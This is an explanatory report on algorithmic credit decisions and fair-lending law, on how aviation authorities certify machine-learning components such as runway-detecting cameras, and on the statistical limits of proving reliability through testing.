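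This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, which may be false. The method is more likely to mislabel Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If they also have higher incomes and approval rates than other Black applicants, leaving them out lowers the measured Black approval rate and can make the gap look larger than it is. A mortgage lender can check its estimates against the race its applicants reported, but the results may not apply to credit cards, which attract different applicants.

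Many banks that estimate applicants' race keep the results from the people who build their models, because they fear that using them would be disparate treatment. An engineer described to Black and colleagues how developers would be told to change a model without seeing what was wrong with it. One institution gives developers a tool that reports basic gaps but not individual applicants' race. It limits how many times they can run the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times could in effect train the model on race. EU law is more permissive because the Digital Omnibus lets a bank use ethnicity data to correct bias when nothing else would work.

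Tests for discrimination mostly cover sex and race. An engineer told researchers that firms had little interest in testing for other protected characteristics because regulators were satisfied without it.

### Turning a score into reasons

When a lender refuses an application, it must send the applicant an adverse action notice that gives the main reasons or explains the right to request them. The reasons must be specific and the ones the lender actually relied on. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists examples from the regulation's sample form, including "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Lenders usually give no more than four reasons.

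A traditional scorecard makes a refusal easy to explain. Each fact about the applicant is worth a fixed number of points, so the lender can report where the applicant lost the most. A model made of decision trees doesn't assign fixed points to each fact, because the effect of one fact may depend on all the others.

A common solution uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) adapts a version that compares the refused applicant with a reference applicant, such as someone who narrowly passed. The software replaces the reference applicant's details with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and records how much the predicted risk rises at each step.

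Suppose the reference applicant has a 4% predicted risk of default and the refused applicant 16%. The only differences are that the refused applicant has nearly reached a credit card limit and recently missed a payment. Being near the card limit alone would raise the reference applicant's risk to 6%, and a missed payment alone would raise it to 9%.

| Order of replacement | Added by high card use | Added by the missed payment |
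|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 2 points | 10 points |
| Missed payment first | 7 points | 5 points |
| Average | 4.5 points | 7.5 points |

The averages add up to the full 12-point difference, and the notice would list the missed payment first. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, but the software can calculate the averages from the model's output for 1,024 combinations of inputs.

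### Whether the reasons are right

The main reason given for refusing credit depends on which successful applicants are used for comparison. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a simulated applicant who had a recent serious delinquency, meaning a badly overdue debt, and was using 53% of the available credit. The delinquency was the main reason for refusal when the applicant was compared with a broad group of people who narrowly passed. With the same model and applicant record, the main reason became credit use when the comparison was with people who passed despite more similar delinquency histories.

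The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders identify the main reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with different groups, including applicants who narrowly passed and all applicants. Two lenders could therefore use the same model, refuse the same person and truthfully give different main reasons. The person might then try to build up a clean payment record or pay down a credit card, depending on the reason given.

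Overlapping information causes another problem. If a model contains two records of the same missed payment, Shapley values can split the effect equally between them, and both could fall out of the top four. Sudjianto and Burakov partly avoid this by treating linked facts, such as a card's balance, limit and percentage used, as one item.

Their simulation also tested methods against a known truth about who would default. It included an effect in which the age of a credit file raised or lowered risk depending on credit use. The measure used in traditional scorecards often missed this effect, while estimates based on the full model's predictions recovered it if the model was accurate. But this test measures what a fact reveals about default, which can differ from why the model refused the loan. If a model wrongly penalises old credit files, an accurate notice has to report that the file's age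 counted against the applicant.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what the model did, but they test for this in many ways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Tests can conflict when, for example, an applicant has both a bankruptcy and several missed payments, and either would be enough for a refusal. If the notice mentions only the bankruptcy, one test keeps the bankruptcy and removes everything else. The model still refuses, so the explanation passes. Another test removes only the bankruptcy. The model still refuses because of the missed payments, so the explanation fails.

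Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine which test to use. The second test seems more useful for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, since a person told only about the bankruptcy could wait years for it to leave the record and be refused again. The researchers also examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons with Shapley values, and found that the rules on notices justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others. A lender can therefore calculate each reason precisely without being able to show that the law requires that calculation rather than another.

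### What the CFPB changed in 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed that language, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Regulation B now states that the Act does not recognise the effects test. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged, according to the text of the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

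Courts, rather than the rule, have the final word on whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Commenters told the CFPB that one federal appeals court had held that the Act does and that two others had assumed so. Mortgages have separate protection under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims. A lender that uses a default model for mortgages can therefore still face such claims under federal law. For car loans and credit cards, much depends on state law and on how courts read the 1974 Act.

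On 29 October 2026, two civil rights and community development groups sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the rule. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the groups, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The suit is the second challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

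The new rule does not change lenders' duty to give reasons. The CFPB had explained that duty in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender cannot use its algorithm's complexity as an excuse for not giving reasons, and in 2023 that a lender cannot pick the closest reason on the sample form if it is not the real one. The circulars only interpret the law, and the requirement for specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would still apply if either circular were withdrawn.

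### State enforcement and the Earnest settlement

States can enforce their own laws against disparate impact, and some have become more active. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Massachusetts had already acted against a lender over its algorithm in July 2025, when Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary decisions by its own staff.

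One of Earnest's models used the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which borrowers associated with a particular college default. The state alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It contains no information about race and may well help to predict repayment, but it makes an applicant's assessment depend partly on what other people did. Earnest also had a "knockout rule" that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), such rules were part of a three-stage process and removed applicants early. A lender that tested only its final model would have missed the applicants rejected by an earlier rule.

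The state also alleged that Earnest had sent inaccurate refusal notices. The company agreed to stop using the college variable and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI, and report regularly to the state. The case settled, so no court ruled on the allegations or on how large a gap would have been unlawful.

### The dispute over disparate-impact liability

The CFPB argues that the Act does not prohibit lending practices for their discriminatory effects alone, because it forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other protected characteristics and lacks the references to effects found in employment and housing laws. Opponents reply that the Act makes intent one factor in setting punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation were intentional. They also cite a 1976 Senate report that endorsed looking at the effects of a lender's practices, but the CFPB gives such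 reports less weight than the Act's text.

The Bureau's policy concern is that lenders will try to avoid liability by considering race, which the Act forbids. Banks' internal firewalls and limits show that lenders take this danger seriously. Opponents of the rule objected that the Bureau's proposal gave no example of a lender doing this. Retraining a model and choosing the version with the smallest gap between racial groups is a borderline case, because the person choosing the model uses race even though the model never does.

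Supporters of the rule add that lenders already want to lend to everyone who will repay. This argument works well for crude exclusions that lose the lender money. It is weaker when two models are equally profitable and one refuses fewer Black applicants, because the lender has no financial reason to choose that model or even to look for it. Liability based on intent would not help either, because a lender that never looked for that model did not intend the extra refusals.

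Lenders also complain that examiners have applied the test inconsistently. Several practitioners who spoke to Black and colleagues agreed that expectations were unclear, and some wanted regulators to set a numerical threshold. A threshold would address the complaint without abolishing liability, but it would encourage banks to stop searching once they reached it.

Commenters also disagreed about how much lenders would change. One predicted that banks would keep their testing programmes because states and private plaintiffs can still sue. But interview participants described federal examinations as a much stronger motive than lawsuits, and one vendor said of lenders, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." A lawyer added that testing without a legal mandate can increase a firm's legal risk. A large mortgage lender still has strong reasons to test, but an online lender that makes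 only personal loans in states without their own disparate-impact rules has far fewer.

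## Certifying machine learning in aircraft

An aircraft maker has to satisfy the aviation authority before an aircraft carries passengers, whereas a bank can put a model that predicts loan defaults into use and learn from the loans that go wrong. The authorities' established method for approving ordinary software does not work for neural networks, the type of machine-learning model that would usually find the runway in a camera image. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a replacement called learning assurance, but its proposed rules are not yet final. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is working out, project by project, what evidence it needs.

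### How authorities approve ordinary software

Engineers start with a hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each aircraft function could fail and classify each failure by its worst likely effect. The classification determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously developers must build the software behind the function. The table gives the usual figures for large passenger aircraft.

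| Effect of the failure | Must be rarer than about | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
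| No effect on safety | No limit | E |

The runway camera's level would depend on how the crew used it. If the pilots could see the runway and used the camera only as a cross-check, a wrong position might be a major failure. If the autopilot relied on the camera to land in fog, an undetected error could be catastrophic. These judgments depend on assumptions about how quickly pilots will notice and correct a fault, and Boeing got those assumptions wrong for the 737 MAX.

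The frequency limits apply to the failure of a function, and authorities do not ask for a failure rate for the code itself. Engineers can measure how fast a valve wears out, but a software fault is present from the start and appears whenever an input triggers it. Authorities therefore assess how carefully the developers worked, and they accept DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) as the standard for this. It has 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D.

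At Levels A to C, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For example, if the system must warn the crew when the aircraft is below 200 feet and the camera has not confirmed the runway, a reviewer can find the line of code with those two conditions. The reviewer can also pick any line and check which requirement it serves. Developers must remove or justify any code that serves none.

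Developers also record structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code their tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The warning would need three tests: one that should trigger it (low and unconfirmed) and two that should not (low and confirmed, high and unconfirmed). Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a feature that nobody requested.

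### Why this fails for a neural network

A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on the total after a simple adjustment. The code for this is short, and the same code could recognise runways or cats, depending on the weights. The training procedure sets the weights, which may number in the millions. Tracing requirements to code therefore shows only that the network multiplies and adds correctly.

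Structural coverage is even less informative. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the units to some degree. One photograph of one airport would be enough, and the network could still draw its box around a taxiway in the next photograph without any line of code malfunctioning.

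The written requirements are also incomplete, because nobody can describe in shapes and colours what every runway looks like. The training images therefore serve as part of the specification. If none of them shows a runway partly covered by snow, the specification has a gap that a reviewer cannot find by reading the written requirements.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work of showing, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must reach a specified performance and handle new inputs. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The conventional standards still apply to the aircraft system around the model.

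EASA describes the objectives in a concept paper, a guidance document whose second issue appeared in March 2024, but leaves developers to choose their own methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) objects that developers have no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods to use.

To find methods that work, EASA commissioned a two-year research project called MLEAP from an Airbus subsidiary, France's national testing laboratory and the software company Numalis. The researchers tried existing methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, spotting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. In May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarised the results in *MLEAP*.

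### Defining the conditions and covering them with data

The maker of the runway camera would first describe the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the whole system will work, such as daytime approaches to paved runways. EASA uses the term "operational design domain" only for the machine-learning component, while carmakers use it for the whole vehicle. In EASA's usage, the operational design domain lists each parameter relevant to the model, with its range and how often different values occur. For the runway detector, these would include the distance to the runway, the viewing angles, the height of the sun and the contrast of the image.

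The developer must trace these parameters back to the wider operational domain and decide what the component should do outside its limits. In fog, for example, it might report that it cannot find a runway instead of giving its best estimate.

The data must then cover this domain. Ten bands of distance, five horizontal angles, five vertical angles, six types of light and four runway surfaces make 6,000 combinations. Even with images of every combination, the developer would not know whether the bands were narrow enough, or whether an unlisted factor, such as glare from wet tarmac, also mattered.

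EASA wants training and test data to be complete and representative, but these aims can conflict. A complete dataset includes every relevant condition, while a representative one includes them in realistic proportions. If a low sun sits directly behind the runway in one landing in 1,000, a representative set of 20,000 images would contain about 20 examples, probably too few to train or test a runway detector. The developer can add more, but must then adjust the test results to estimate how often the detector would fail in normal service.

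Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and experts had to interpret every result. The methods gave useful information about tables and images but not about speech. Completeness is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing the full range of what the data should represent. An authority that accepts a claim of complete data therefore still relies heavily on expert judgment.

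Developers may use other AI tools to prepare the data, for example to label the runway's corners in each image. Under the approach that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, such a tool may not need its own approval if someone independently checks all its output. If the developer relies on unchecked labels, the tool needs supporting evidence in proportion to the risk.

### Training and generalisation

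EASA's guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. They do this on the ground and then freeze the model. EASA prefers that developers show the finished model is sound without relying on the quality of the training software. If they do rely on it, they must also qualify that software.

The model must also generalise, meaning that it must perform well on images it has never seen. EASA asks for a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest bounds sets the limit at

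√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where m is the number of training examples, N is the number of different models that training could have produced, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 training examples and accepts a δ of 5%. A tiny network with 100 weights, each stored in 8 bits, could take 2⁸⁰⁰ different forms, and the limit on the gap between its error rates on training and new examples would be about 5.3 percentage points. If it made errors on 2% of the training examples, the developer could be 95% confident that its error rate on new ones was below about 7.3%. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the limit would exceed 1,000 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

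Galibert and colleagues found a similar pattern with more sophisticated bounds, which are tighter. The bounds they tested were informative for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, which have many layers and are the usual choice for images. The simple bound above also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same conditions as the new data. Fifty frames from one landing approach are closer to one example than to 50 independent ones, and conditions at an unfamiliar airport may differ from those in the examples.

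Developers therefore also need statistical tests, simulations and analysis of individual errors. Galibert and colleagues warn that an accuracy of 95% does not show how the other 5% of cases are distributed. If the runway detector's errors were scattered single frames, the system could compare each frame with its neighbours and discard any that did not match, but if the errors all occurred at one airport, the detector could be wrong throughout the approach.

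### Robustness and the installed model

A robust model keeps working when its input changes, for example because of dirt on the lens or an unusual shadow across the runway. Developers can test robustness by altering thousands of images and measuring the results. Mathematical proofs can cover every small change of a given kind, but Galibert and colleagues found that most apply only around particular inputs. A proof that a runway detector tolerates slight dimming of one image does not cover images of a different runway. The researchers recommend combining statistical tests, proofs and trials in realistic conditions.

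The last step is to check the model on the aircraft's own equipment. Developers train the model on powerful computers, but avionics processors are slower and may store each weight with fewer digits, which can slightly change its measurements. Suppose the system judged distance only from the apparent width of the runway, and a runway 5,000 metres away appeared 10 pixels wide. If the installed model measured 9 pixels, it would put the runway about 5,560 metres away.

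Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to compare the installed model with the trained one in the complete system or software, because testing the parts separately cannot show whether the two models still behave alike. If the maker later changes the processor, it has to work out which earlier evidence still applies.

EASA also expects explanations suited to the people who use them. Engineers need to investigate why the detector chose a taxiway, perhaps with a heat map showing which parts of the image influenced it most. Pilots need to know in time whether they can trust the current position. If nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects extra safety measures for the remaining risk.

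### How much authority the system has

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how they share work with people. The table adds an example for the runway camera at each level.

| EASA level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorts recorded landing images for later study |
| 1, assistance | Helps a person take in information (1A) or make a decision (1B) | Outlines the runway on a display, or recommends abandoning the landing |
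| 2, human-AI teaming | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight | Steers the approach while a pilot supervises |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human involvement at the time | Lands an aircraft that has no pilot on board |

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. A Level 1 display only gives advice, but it could still contribute to a catastrophic accident if the crew had no other way to find the runway.

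EASA initially accepts machine learning only in components that do not need assurance Level A or B. A developer cannot get a lower level by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system. A runway detector used as a cross-check could therefore be eligible, but one that an autopilot depends on to land in fog would not be eligible yet.

### EASA's proposed rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI in all areas of aviation. It applies to Levels 1 and 2 and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to keep their training and test data independent, monitor performance in service and keep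 traceable records, and models could not continue learning in flight.

The general specifications do not by themselves change the rules for designing aircraft, training pilots or controlling air traffic, so a second proposal is meant to connect them to those rules. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and rule sets to amend. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* reported that EASA intended to publish the second proposal in 2026.

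EASA does not appear to have published its second proposal. An EASA list of consultations did not include it in late July, and Ryan described it as still to come on 10 September. Comments on the first proposal closed on 10 March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its replies when Ryan wrote.

EASA can approve a neural network through a special condition, an extra requirement for a design that existing rules do not fully address. EASA wrote one, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after applicants asked to include neural networks in aircraft. It requires the applicant to meet every relevant objective in the first issue of the concept paper, which makes otherwise voluntary guidance compulsory for that project.

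On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the responsible person is somewhere else or not present at all. It also adds symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning needs different evidence about data because assessors have no fixed set of examples with correct answers to inspect.

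### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA began formal work on machine learning around 2022 and published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the roadmap contains principles but no detailed certification rules. The FAA wants to use existing methods where they are adequate, start with functions that can do little harm, and learn from real projects before it writes general requirements. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and its first approvals will cover only learned AI.

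The FAA and the applicant can write an issue paper for each new design, recording how the applicant will show that the design meets existing rules. Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a Level D function, one where a poor recommendation would have only a minor effect. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results. The FAA then agreed on a method of compliance.

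The altitude network is easier to check than a runway detector because the conventional algorithm can supply the expected answer for each test, while no formula or table gives the runway's position in every possible camera image. Networks that compress the large tables in some collision-avoidance systems are also easier to check, because the tables supply the expected answers. Werner and colleagues describe a proposed design that combines such networks with a safety net to keep the compressed data correct.

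In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model that applicants would have to turn into requirements. The table applies them to the runway detector.

| Characteristic | Question about the runway detector |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its boxes match the known runway positions? |
| Behaviour | What does it do inside its operational design domain, and what does it do in fog? |
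| Expected error | How large an error is likely on a new image? |
| Level of confidence | How certain is that estimate? |
| Sensitivity | How far does the box move if the image changes slightly? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover every valid kind of input? |

### A joint standard

Aircraft makers want one method that both authorities accept, as they have with DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce one. The standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324, and follows a W-shaped process much like EASA's. EUROCAE opened a draft for consultation from August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. It is unclear whether they have done so.

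When it is published, the first edition will cover only assurance Levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. Supporting material will take longer. In 2025, EUROCAE listed June 2027 as the target for a document on handling reinforcement learning.

EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support its rules. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers build a model and not enough on the model installed in the aircraft. This concern is reasonable, since a team could follow every step of a good process and still produce a poor detector. But testing the finished detector leaves the hardest problem in the process unsolved, because the measurements are only as good as the test images. The FAA also lists data completeness among its concerns, and MLEAP found no reliable way to measure it.

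### What authorities have approved

The FAA's agreement with Collins covers a way of showing compliance and does not approve equipment for sale. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of AI by the end of 2025. Neither authority appears to have publicly announced approval of a neural network for a passenger aircraft since then. EASA lists visual landing guidance as a possible use, but Airbus still describes its work on it as research.

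More advanced systems may take much longer to approve. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035. Level 3B systems, whose decisions a person cannot override, would follow in 2050. The proposed rules already cover Level 2, so developers could have requirements for Level 2 systems years before an authority approves one.

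Companies mostly present their cockpit products as assistants. Kairós Aeroespacial's system, one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference, organises information and compares options for the crew. Ryan quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

### Comments from pilots and industry

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to remain the only decision-makers. It told Halldale that rules should not give AI, at its current stage of development, even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This conflicts with EASA's Level 2, in which a system acts automatically while a person supervises. EASA acknowledges that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, and requires that the person have a workable role, with training, alerts and a means of taking over. For example, a pilot who has watched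 the camera guide hundreds of good approaches may be slow to react when it picks the wrong runway.

The pilots also want authorities to hold AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system and to reject "black boxes" whose workings nobody can understand or trace. The same standards are hard to apply literally, because coverage tests that are useful for ordinary code reveal almost nothing about a neural network. Rejecting black boxes could rule out most image-recognition networks, depending on how much understanding the authority required. The runway camera is possible because EASA is willing to accept other safety measures in place of a full explanation, but EASA must then decide case by case when those measures are strong enough.

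The use of data collected from pilots is also disputed. The association wants manufacturers to use the data only with pilots' collective consent and to compensate pilots for its commercial value. If pilots refused, a developer might have fewer recordings of real approaches and rely more on simulated ones. The runway experiments showed that simulated images can be a poor substitute for images from another source.

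CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, favourably described EASA's proposal as a set of high-level requirements that do not depend on a particular technology. CAE was also in the group that helped draft it, along with the FAA, Amazon, Thales and Boeing, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, worry most about having to certify the same system twice. They argue that separate European and American requirements could make some useful systems too expensive to develop, including ones that help helicopter crews find casualties or avoid obstacles. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which each authority recognises the other's findings. Their employers would save money, but passengers could also benefit if engineers spent less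 time rewriting evidence and more time testing. However, under mutual recognition, a weakness that one authority missed could reach aircraft in both Europe and the United States.

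## How much testing can prove

A system can pass every test and still fail too often. A runway detector that fails on 1 approach in 200 has a 61% chance of handling 100 approaches without an error. Developers can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from a test record with no failures, but for the rates required in aviation, the record would have to cover hundreds of thousands of years. They therefore look for other evidence, including mathematical proof.

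### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

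p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon whose first 60 patients all survived an operation can rule out only a death rate above about 5%.

To show that a detector fails on fewer than 1 approach in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 approaches without a failure, or about 4,700 if the detector fails once. Even a detector three times better than required, which fails on average once in 3,000 approaches, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

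The same calculation works for hours of operation.

| Required failure rate | Clean hours needed | One system running non-stop | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The last row is the usual limit for a catastrophic failure on a large passenger aircraft.

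### What the formula assumes

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, notes that the rule requires independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability of failure. Real tests often don't meet these conditions.

The trials must reflect the conditions in which the system will be used. If low sun dazzles the camera on 1 landing in 500 and the test pilots fly only around midday, 3,000 approaches without a failure provide no evidence about the landings most likely to go wrong. The trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 approaches took place at 30 airports, and the detector fails at particular airports rather than at random, the test has closer to 30 independent trials. It could then rule out only failure at more than about 10% of airports.

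The system must also stay the same. Retraining the detector, or fixing the one error that a test uncovered, restarts the count because the old record cannot show whether the new version has a new fault. Even an unchanged model can become less reliable if the conditions it is used in change, as the US mortgage models did when lenders began to behave differently.

Finally, the bound holds only if assessors recognise every failure. If they notice only half, it doubles to 6/n. Doctors miss some cases of sepsis altogether, and a bank never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't correct for these missed failures.

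### Butler and Finelli's argument

In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing can measure the reliability such software needs. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

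Butler and Finelli also examined the common shortcut of fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

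The argument is weaker for systems that act rarely and that developers can test quickly. By the same calculation, a system that receives one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing to produce a failure. A bank can quickly run a loan-default model on a million old loans, but the number of loans with known outcomes limits the testing. The argument still holds for a runway camera, because it processes a stream of images on every approach.

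Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also found that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

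### Evidence from before the test

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. They express it as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that priors based on real information are especially valuable when no failure has occurred, because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results. After n tests without a failure, for example, one standard neutral prior gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, and another gives about 1.9/n.

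In the simplest version, prior evidence worth m clean trials lowers the bound from 3/n to 3/(n + m). A developer with 3,000 clean hours who wants to claim fewer than one failure per billion hours would need prior evidence worth almost 3 billion clean hours. The test would contribute one millionth of the total. Long experience with conventional landing aids cannot supply that evidence for a neural network, which fails in different ways.

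### Backup systems

A second system can take over when the first fails. If two runway detectors each fail on 1 landing in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 landing in a million. Developers could test each detector to confirm its failure rate, then calculate the combined rate.

The calculation holds only if the detectors fail independently. Suppose glare affects 1 landing in 500, and each detector fails on a random half of those landings, regardless of whether the other fails, and on no others. Each still fails on 1 landing in 1,000, but both fail on 1 landing in 2,000, which is 500 times the 1 in 1,000,000 expected from independent failures. This happens even if the two detectors share no code.

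Programs written by people also tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program, then ran them on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Two learned detectors may also fail together because they were trained on the same images, with the same labelling mistakes and the same weather conditions missing. Bougacha and colleagues point out that recent studies of vision-based landing typically rely on private data or on images from a single simulator. Two detectors trained on the same simulator could share any weakness that its images cause. A better backup would use a different kind of sensor, such as satellite navigation, which glare does not affect.

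Developers can run both systems on the same test cases and count how often both fail. This can show that the failures are not independent, but it cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the joint failure rate at about 1 in 3 billion hours, which is about 300 times too low.

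### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks a system's outputs during use and rejects those that look wrong. Valentin, Katz and colleagues built one for a camera-based landing system by adapting a method that detects faulty satellite navigation signals (*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, 2025).

The neural network locates known points on the runway, such as its corners, and estimates its uncertainty about each. The system uses these points to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation, then works out where the points should appear in the image. If the two sets of points differ by more than the estimated uncertainty allows, the monitor rejects the result. Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, so two extra measurements are available to reveal an error.

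The geometric check is necessary because, as Valentin and colleagues warn, the network can be highly confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. But the check can't detect when the network picks the wrong one of two parallel runways of the same size, because all four corners still fit together perfectly.

A monitor also needs evidence that it works. If the detector is wrong on 1 landing in 1,000, and a dangerous error may get through on at most 1 landing in a billion, the monitor can miss at most one in a million of the detector's errors. By the rule of three, developers would have to test the monitor on about 3 million detector errors and find that it caught them all. Those errors would have to resemble the ones that occur in service, and developers cannot collect many of those before the aircraft flies.

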